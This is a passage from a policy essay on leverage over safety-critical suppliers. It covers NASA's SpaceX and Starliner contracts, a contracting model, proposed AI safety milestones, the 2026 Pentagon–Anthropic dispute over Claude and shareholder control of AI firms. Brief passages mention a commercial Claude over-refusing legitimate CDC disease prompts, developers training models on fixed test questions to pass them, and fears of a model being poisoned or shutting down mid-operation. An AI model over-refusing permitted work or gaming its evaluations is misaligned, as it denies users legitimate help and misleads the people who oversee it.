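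NASA could end an agreement only if the company agreed, if the company missed its milestones, or if something beyond NASA's control required it, such as Congress not providing the money. The companies owned nearly all the technical data, and NASA staff could not use it on other projects. The companies could also decline NASA's engineering advice on anything but safety, though they rarely did.

NASA still had several chances to refuse:

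1. **Milestone reviews.** NASA's specialists examined the company's documents and test data, usually for two or three weeks, and filed objections, sometimes as many as 600. NASA's project manager decided which ones the company had to answer. The company chaired the final meeting, but it got no money until NASA had accepted the result.
2. **The station's rules.** A spacecraft that did go to the station had to meet its safety requirements. When SpaceX asked to combine its last two demonstration flights, NASA hesitated for months over the risk. It agreed on condition that Dragon spend extra days in orbit for checks.
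3. **Certification.** NASA must certify a spacecraft before it carries crews regularly. In December 2012 it went back to ordinary government contracts for this work, because it wanted more oversight of vehicles that would carry people.
4. **Its own astronauts.** The passengers were NASA's people, so it could refuse to put them on board, either at launch or for the trip home.

The last two mattered more because Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, from writing safety rules for passengers.

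NASA could also buy safety directly. When Congress added $300 million to the cargo programme for 2011, NASA gave SpaceX $118 million of it for 18 extra milestones, including tests of the capsule in a vacuum and of interference between its electrical systems. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had proposed several of these tests in 2006, but that they were cut from the original agreement because NASA could not afford them. The leverage formula doesn't cover this situation, in which SpaceX was willing to run the tests but had nobody to pay for them.

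The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire, called the cargo programme "extremely successful" in its report for 2013. The panel gave much of the credit to NASA's managers and technical staff, and warned that the fixed-price agreements alone did not explain the result.

### SpaceX's two lost rockets

On 28 June 2015 a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the station broke apart a little over two minutes after launch. SpaceX led the investigation and concluded that a strut holding a helium tank had broken at a fraction of the load it was supposed to bear. NASA engineers reviewed the accident separately and blamed SpaceX's own design, because the company had used an industrial-grade part in a critical place where an aerospace-grade one would normally go, and had not tested it enough. A year earlier, Hackler had written that SpaceX's engineers found ready-made parts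 much cheaper than parts made for space and just as reliable.

On 1 September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on its launch pad while SpaceX was fuelling it for a test, destroying a customer's satellite. A helium tank was again involved. Nobody was hurt in either accident, but SpaceX planned to fuel the same type of rocket with astronauts on board, and the safety panel had raised concerns about this. NASA accepted the plan in 2018, provided that SpaceX first demonstrated the procedure. It also required SpaceX to redesign the helium tanks and fly the final version of the rocket seven times before it carried astronauts.

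The seven-flight condition was easy to verify, and SpaceX could not meet it with paperwork. Meeting it also cost SpaceX little, because other customers paid for many of its launches. SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020 and won NASA's certification that year. By February 2026, its crew capsules had flown 20 times with 78 people, according to ArcaMax.

### Boeing's Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule had problems on every mission before it carried anyone. In December 2019, a clock error made it burn so much fuel that it could not reach the station. In 2021, 13 valves stuck shut during a countdown. On its second uncrewed flight, in May 2022, it reached the station, but three thrusters failed. NASA and Boeing formed a joint team to review the 2019 flight. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator wrote that the early investigations often stopped at the immediate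 cause of a failure or accepted it as unexplained.

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Starliner on 5 June 2024. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Engineers recovered four of them and Starliner docked. After a summer of tests, NASA sent the capsule home empty in September, and the astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent. According to *We failed them*, The Space Review's account of NASA's February 2026 investigation report, losing one more would have killed anyone on board. NASA was right to keep the astronauts off, and it could do so because they worked for NASA and SpaceX could bring them back.

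The investigators found three main causes, all organizational. NASA had been so hands-off in the early years that it did not know enough to judge the capsule. Boeing's weak engineering management had let the thrusters run outside the conditions for which it had qualified them. And NASA's crew programme wanted two successful suppliers so much that it accepted more risk. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that the thrusters might overheat, but NASA accepted this risk for the crewed flight without solving the problem.

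Some people in the meetings about the return felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Others described yelling and said that optimists seemed to be lobbying for Starliner. Scientific American reports that staff from outside Boeing and the crew programme felt particularly excluded. The schedule added to the pressure, as the team spent 41 months of the five years before the launch within six months of a planned launch date.

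NASA never used its limited contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it never fully analysed the simulator's failures. NASA OIG found that the agency had accepted unrealistic schedules and had been overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using parts that had flown before. In the formula, d was low because NASA chose not to examine data it had a right to see.

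NASA was also slow to admit that anything serious had happened. The crew programme first investigated itself. Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation influenced the decision not to declare a mishap, although the cost was a hundred times the threshold for the most serious class. NASA took 21 months to place the flight in that class. The safety panel argued in December 2025 that an earlier declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide how to bring the crew home.

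A week after the report, NASA replaced two senior managers, including the head of the crew programme, according to *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. It had already cut Boeing's firm order from six flights to four and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo. In May 2026 it moved to order six more flights from SpaceX, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported. But in an audit, the inspector general questioned $127.9 million of payments to Boeing and found that NASA had authorised flights too early. A customer loses the main advantage of a milestone contract if it pays before it knows whether a flight will happen.

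NASA's wish for two suppliers contributed to the danger, but it also allowed the astronauts to get home. It is hard to see how NASA could give up that goal. While SpaceX has the only certified American capsule, NASA has little power to threaten it with the loss of its business. A second supplier would restore some of that power, provided NASA is willing to let it fail.

### Why a contractor cuts the wrong costs

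A fixed price rewards a company for every dollar it saves, including savings that the buyer would have refused. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built a model of this problem and applied it mainly to private prisons. In the model, a government pays a manager a fixed price P₀ for a basic service. The manager can spend effort e on cutting costs and effort i on improving quality, both measured in money. The public's benefit B and the manager's cost C are then

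B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost by saving it, and β(i) is the gain from improving quality, minus the cost of the improvement. The contract cannot cover these changes because neither side could prove them to a court, though both can see them.

The best outcome for everyone together makes c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i as large as possible. Effort should rise until the last dollar of it brings exactly one dollar of benefit:

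−b′(e) + c′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

The marks denote the change that one more dollar of effort brings. A private contractor that owns the facility can cut costs without asking and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for better quality it must bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor's profit is P₀ − C₀ + c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i, so it chooses

c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1

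The lost quality b has dropped out of the contractor's decision. A public manager, by contrast, needs the government's permission for either change and so has to take b into account. But the manager receives only part of the gain, because the government could hire someone else and still keep a share 1 − λ of it. The conditions become

(λ/2)(−b′(e) + c′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

The contractor cuts costs too much, and the public manager does too little of everything.

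Suppose, in millions of dollars, that c(e) = 20√e, b(e) = e and β(i) = 8√i, and that λ is one half. One more dollar of cost-cutting effort then saves 10/√e dollars. The contractor stops when this equals 1, at e = 100. By then it has saved $200 million and destroyed $100 million of quality, and the remaining gain has gone on its effort. Solving the other conditions in the same way gives these results:

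| | Effort on cutting costs | Money saved | Quality lost | Effort on quality | Quality gained | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 25 | 100 | 25 | 16 | 32 | 66 |
| Private contractor | 100 | 200 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Public manager | 4 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 39 |

Now suppose the government can write tests into the contract that prevent all the harm but still allow the savings, so that b is zero. The net gain from the private contractor rises to $112 million, while the public manager's rises only to about $51 million. Hart and colleagues made this argument for buying weapons from private companies, since a buyer can state exactly how a weapon must perform.

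The model assumes that nobody can verify a company's costs, which rules out cost-plus payment, so it does not directly compare NASA's two types of contract. But NASA owned the Apollo spacecraft and could approve or reject changes, so in that respect its old contracts resemble public ownership, whereas Boeing and SpaceX own their capsules.

SpaceX's choice of a cheaper strut part is close to what the model predicts. Boeing's thruster problems are too, although the investigators blamed poor engineering management and did not show that Boeing was trying to save money. Other parts of the record fit the model less well. Boeing's bad work cost it more than $2 billion, while the contractor in the model keeps its savings. SpaceX and Boeing had very different results under the same kind of contract. SpaceX was also selling launches to other customers, who could leave if its rockets failed. Hart and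 colleagues note that this kind of competition makes private supply safer, but the basic model has only one buyer.

The model also overestimates governments, because it assumes they can observe the quality they are getting. NASA could not observe it well enough. One of the paper's prison cases is closer to NASA's situation. A company called ESMOR underbid a rival to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, then hired former warehouse guards and broke its training obligations. A riot broke out in June 1995, and the guards ran away. The contract had covered training, but the immigration service had not done what it could to enforce it.

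### Which AI safety measures could be milestones?

A government that pays for an AI system could withhold money until the developer shows that the system is safe enough. This would work only for requirements with a date and a clear result that someone outside the company can check. To test security, a hired team could spend 30 days trying to steal the model, and the government would pay the developer once it had fixed the weaknesses they found. The government could also require the developer to show in an unannounced drill that it can shut down every running copy within an hour, or to give an outside laboratory six weeks with the finished model before release.

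A promise that a model has no dangerous abilities is much harder to write down, because testers can report only the abilities they managed to bring out. A contract cannot easily specify that a model will behave well in situations nobody has thought of, or that the developer's staff will feel free to object to a launch. These are the AI equivalents of b(e). A developer short of time would probably cut back on them first, as long as it could still pass the tests.

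A developer could easily meet some milestones without making its AI safer. Hart and colleagues found that accreditation standards for American prisons often required a written policy and left its content to the prison. A milestone for publishing an AI safety policy would have the same weakness. Fixed test questions would be little better, because a developer could train its model on them. An outside body would have to write fresh questions and keep them secret.

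NASA's experience suggests some terms for such a contract. Starliner's thrusters ran hotter in flight than Boeing had qualified them to run. An AI model that passes its tests in a chat window may likewise be dangerous once it can run programs and use the internet, so the contract should require tests in the conditions of real use. NASA also made SpaceX fly the final version of its rocket seven times. AI developers change their models often, so a rule that any substantial change restarts the tests would cost them much more than it cost SpaceX.

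The developer should earn the testing payment for running the tests fully and reporting the results, even if the model fails. If it earned the money only for a pass, it would have a reason to choose weak tests. A separate clause could forbid release until the model passes. The contract should also require the developer to show that the model is safe, so that officials with doubts do not have to prove it dangerous.

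Paying for results works only if the buyer employs people who can tell a good test from a bad one. Two weeks before the Starliner report, Isaacman ordered NASA to rebuild its own engineering staff and rely less on outside firms, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. The inspector general later warned that a staff shortage could still delay NASA's oversight of Starliner.

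## The government as a customer of AI companies

NASA paid for spacecraft that nobody would have built without its money. A government that buys a commercial AI model has less leverage than NASA did, because the developer has already built the model for other customers. But a government also has powers that ordinary customers lack. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use those powers to make Anthropic drop two safety restrictions on the military's use of Claude.

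### What a buyer can ask for

A government can investigate a supplier before signing a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. Claude also had to pass FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services.

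A government customer can test the AI models it uses. Cloud companies and the defense department check each new Claude model before approving it for military use. Evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. They show whether a model suits the department, which has less reason to pay for tests of the harm the model could do to everyone else.

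Civilian purchasing rules require some safety evidence. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its likely effects, though it exempted national security systems. A second memorandum, in December 2025, required agencies to obtain documents from suppliers of language models, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's design and limits. Its main purpose was to keep political bias out of the models. Neither memorandum required developers to show that their models lacked dangerous abilities.

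The government can exclude a supplier from future work by suspending or debarring it, under rules that normally give the company a chance to respond. Separate laws let it exclude products from sensitive systems as a "supply chain risk".

AI vendors also set conditions through usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a briefing for federal contractors, describes these policies as common among vendors.

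### What the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. In August the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, made deals with Anthropic and OpenAI for a nominal $1. An agency that pays $1 has almost no money to withhold, although it can still threaten to stop using the product.

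The $200 million is a ceiling, so the department may have spent much less. Spread evenly over two years, the full amount would be $100 million a year, or about 0.2% of the $47 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reported for Anthropic in May 2026. If the department had spent it all in one year, the share would have been about 0.4%.

Under the leverage formula, the threat to cancel the contract was worth at most $100 million a year, even assuming that the department was certain to notice a refusal and cancel, and that Anthropic could not replace the income. A safety delay that reduced Anthropic's sales by 2% for six weeks would cost slightly more. The contract mattered more in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller, and military approval may have helped it win other customers. But by 2026 the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to adopt an expensive measure by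 threatening the contract alone.

### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

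In the autumn of 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing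 industry in the interest of national security, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as either dangerous or essential, which suggests that the Pentagon also depended on its supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

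The Pentagon's argument began with who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Laws already limit what the armed forces may do, and elected leaders answer for their decisions, but Amodei was not elected. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, so the principle seems to have mattered more to it than any immediate plan. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a research group allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

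Officials also doubted that they could rely on Claude in combat. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. He said Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits, an arrangement that a commander under fire could hardly accept. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put into the court record linked the episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the sanctions that the company did not object to the use.

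Anthropic answered that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to act lawfully was not enough because AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". It also denied that it could interfere in an operation. It cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it, so the disputed limits existed only as written terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

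### The court rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law at issue in her court concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on contract terms did not fit that description.

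Lin also doubted the official reasons. Michael dated his four-page justification 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." The government stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the department could test new versions before using them. The law required Hegseth to decide that no less drastic measure was reasonably available and to notify Congress, but his letters to the committees did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

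The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot use old versions forever. The majority raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Defense News,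 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. She wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

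The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both designation rulings can stand. The judges disagreed more sharply about motive. The appeals court held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin held that it had retaliated against public criticism. Michael's memo supports both views, because he complains in it about the terms and about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The worry about reliability can explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. It does not easily explain Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

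On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

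### Leverage beyond the contract

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the Pentagon contract could bring in each year. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government did not rebut it. Most of the loss would come from companies that work for the military and would have to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

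Anthropic refused anyway. It told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected to win some of its case, which would lower p, the chance that the government could carry out its threat. An ordinary customer can leave without giving a reason, but a government that uses its legal powers to punish a supplier has to justify that use before a judge. The damage turned out to be limited, since Anthropic made its record share sale in November while the designation was still in force.

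The threat may have had more effect on other companies. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, a competitor, called "safety theater" in an internal memo. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment.

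### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

Buyers often have good reasons to want a model with fewer limits. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has to ask about dangerous diseases, but in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

Even before the dispute, the military version of Claude had weaker protections than the commercial one. The commercial version has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. The military version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything. If a government customer misused the model, Anthropic would probably not know.

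The Pentagon pressed its AI suppliers hard on risks to the military itself. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months and tested the company's models because a leak or failure would hurt the military. It has less reason to protect people outside the contract, and Hegseth's January memorandum told officials to remove limits that might protect them. Competition also pushes developers to drop such limits, because one that keeps them can lose the sale to one that doesn't.

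The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law does not depend on an official's policy goals. A later secretary might use it to exclude a developer that refused safety tests, on the ground that the department could not trust an untested model. Congress could act without waiting for such a secretary, because the Pentagon buys AI with appropriated money. It could forbid the department to spend money on any model that had not passed a specified outside test, or on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits would bind the department whatever its contracts with suppliers allowed.

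## What shareholders, suppliers and lenders can demand

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon partly because it had much larger sources of money. In November 2026 its share sales raised about $117 billion after fees, more than a thousand times what the military contract could have been worth in a year. But Anthropic sold the shares on terms that give outside holders very little say, including over safety measures. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, have sold shares on similar terms.

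A shareholder can normally help elect directors, put proposals to the company's annual meeting, read the disclosures the law requires, sue, or sell. Suppliers and lenders depend on the terms of their contracts.

### Electing directors

The board of directors hires the chief executive and can order a test or delay a product, so choosing directors would be a shareholder's most powerful way to obtain a safety measure. How many votes a shareholder has depends on the class of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes five classes:

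- Class A, the ordinary shares that anyone can buy on the stock exchange, with one vote each;
- Class N, which has the same financial rights as Class A but no vote except where the law requires one, and which belongs mainly to business partners;
- Class F, a single share that belongs to a company set up by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters;
- Class T, a single share through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the shareholders, elects a majority of the board;
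- Class E, for employees other than the founders, who can vote only on a few limited matters.

Class F, T and E shares carry no right to profits. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. If all the Class A votes went to one board candidate and the votes from the founders' share went to another, the founders' candidate would win.

The general vote fills three of Anthropic's seven board seats and the trust fills the other four, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Ordinary holders acting together therefore cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

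Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, so more than a quarter of the company carries no general vote. If either sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares become Class A and gain votes, but the 49.9% limit still applies.

The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. This estimate is based on the 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, that Anthropic put into its own charitable fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the special share would keep its 50.1% even after they did.

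Ordinary holders could still have influence in two situations. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote their share, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The share also disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to the holding company for 90 days. Ordinary holders would then elect three directors, still a minority of the board.

| Company | Who controls the general vote | Share of the vote | How |
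|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 50.1% | One special share |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.9% | Shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | Shares with ten votes each |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | about 85% before its share sale | Shares with ten votes each, which also elect most of the board |

Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, notes in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that the founders of Alphabet and Meta own less than 20% of each company's economic value. Ervine (2026) reports in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* that only holders of SpaceX's ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls those shares.

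This concentration of votes lets a founder hold back a profitable model, or release a dangerous one, without worrying that investors will elect a board that reverses the decision. Safety therefore depends on the founders' judgement, and outside shareholders who come to distrust that judgement cannot replace them. At Anthropic, the trust could act through its majority on the board. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the person investors would want to restrain also controls the election of the directors.

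Outside shareholders sometimes use director elections to show displeasure. At Meta's 2026 meeting, John Elkann kept his board seat with 82.7% of the vote, but the blog post *Meta AGM Results* calculated that he won 44.6% when Zuckerberg's shares were excluded. Elkann had missed more board and committee meetings than most other directors, which may explain the opposition better than any policy does.

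### AI proposals at annual meetings

A federal rule lets qualifying shareholders put a proposal in the company's voting papers for all shareholders to vote on. The result does not bind the company, though managers can feel pressure to take it seriously (Attanayake, 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*).

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta faced at least ten shareholder proposals about AI in 2026, more than in any previous year. All failed, with average support of 7.6%, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that three proposals on the risks of Alphabet's AI to free speech, public welfare and human rights also failed in 2025.

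The founders' votes make outside support for shareholder proposals look smaller than it is. Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates them by assuming that every ten-vote share went against the proposals. On a proposal about the data Alphabet uses to train AI, holders cast 1.51 billion votes in favour and 10.81 billion against. Removing the 8.36 billion votes attached to ten-vote shares leaves 2.45 billion against and raises support from 12.2% to 37.6%.

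The table gives the same kind of estimate for other proposals. The outside figures for 2025 are rougher because they assume the founders cast the same proportion of the votes as in 2026.

| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | All votes | Outside the founders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
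| Alphabet 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta 2026 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta 2026 | Data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.3% | about 38% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Outside assessment of AI-driven advertising and human rights | 14.3% | about 44% |
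| Meta 2025 | Report on oversight of AI training data | 9.9% | about 32% |

The advertising result comes from PRI, a network of investors. A third or more of outside votes is a lot of support for a proposal that the board opposes. But none of these AI proposals won a majority of outside votes, so they would have failed even if the founders had not voted. The founders' control does explain why proposals to give every share one vote failed, since those got an estimated 95.9% of outside votes at Alphabet and 85.2% at Meta.

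AI proposals also did poorly at Amazon, which has no special class of founder shares. The most popular, a request for a report on how AI data centres affect Amazon's climate targets, won 18.4% of the vote, down from 20.1% in 2025. A proposal for a worker-oriented council to advise on AI won 0.001%. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution.

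The proposals also asked for little that would directly reduce the risk of a serious accident. Most requested a report, and none of those in the table would have required a company to test a model before release or to delay its release. The proposal on Alphabet's audit committee came closest to changing who is responsible. Alphabet's board opposed that proposal partly because the company had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year. Shareholder pressure may have helped bring about the new committee, but the timing alone is not enough to show that.

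Recent changes at the SEC have made it easier for companies to keep shareholder proposals from a vote. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could leave a proposal out of their voting papers. Amazon made 12 such requests in 2025. The staff agreed with five, the sponsors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In November 2025 the SEC said it would stop reviewing most requests. In 2026 Amazon sent seven notices that it planned to leave a proposal out, and none of those proposals reached a vote.

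On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing the rule, saying it exceeded the agency's legal authority. SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. No US state requires companies to publish such proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. More than a dozen state treasurers objected that the change would "suppress shareholder governance". If the SEC adopts the change, a developer could leave every AI proposal out of its proxy materials unless its own rules forbade that. Managers could also more freely cast votes that shareholders had entrusted to them against proposals raised at the meeting, although each shareholder could opt out.

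### What securities law makes companies publish

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its finances, its owners and the main risks to its business. In its filing, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and revealed how much it owes for computing.

These rules exist to help people decide whether to buy shares, so they do not require a developer to publish its safety tests. A general warning about catastrophe may even protect the company, because investors who have read it will find it hard to claim later that the company hid the danger. The SEC checks what companies disclose, not whether their business is safe, and every prospectus carries a notice that the commission has not approved the shares.

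Disclosure is more useful when something that affects safety also affects the value of the company. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing did not mention that xAI's co-founders had left after SpaceX bought xAI. The group was concerned about xAI's value without them, but somebody worried about xAI's models would also want to know they had left.

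Investors may soon get less information in a convenient form. In September the SEC also proposed to stop requiring companies to share annual reports with their shareholders, arguing that the yearly filings already contain the financial information. Large shareholders would no longer have to file a public notice when they urge others to vote a certain way. These notices help outsiders see which investors are campaigning and why.

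### Lawsuits

Investors who think a company misled them can sue it, usually in a class action, because one small holder's loss would be less than the cost of a lawyer. Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf for harming it. If directors ignored clear warnings about a model that then caused an expensive disaster, a derivative suit would be the natural way for shareholders to hold them responsible. Directors who expected such a suit might be more careful.

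SpaceX has closed off much of this route by incorporating in Texas. Under Texas law, Ervine explains, directors and officers are liable only if they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, or exceeded the company's powers. Carelessness about a dangerous product would probably not be enough. Texas also lets a company bar derivative suits by anyone who holds less than 3% of it, and SpaceX has done so. To give an idea of how high that threshold can be, 3% of Anthropic, a Delaware company without this rule, would cost more than $40 billion at the offering price of $83.

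SpaceX also requires shareholders to take many disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The SEC had recently changed its policy to allow this, and SpaceX was the first large company to include such a requirement in a public share sale, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). SpaceX's rules forbid class actions, jury trials and combining similar claims. The company has also opted into Texas's limits on shareholder proposals.

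Arbitration is usually private, which matters for safety because court cases make documents public. The lawsuit over the Pentagon's ban on Claude revealed the dates and emails that led the judge to doubt the official reasons for the ban. If a dispute about a dangerous model were heard in private, a few shareholders might receive compensation while everyone else remained uninformed.

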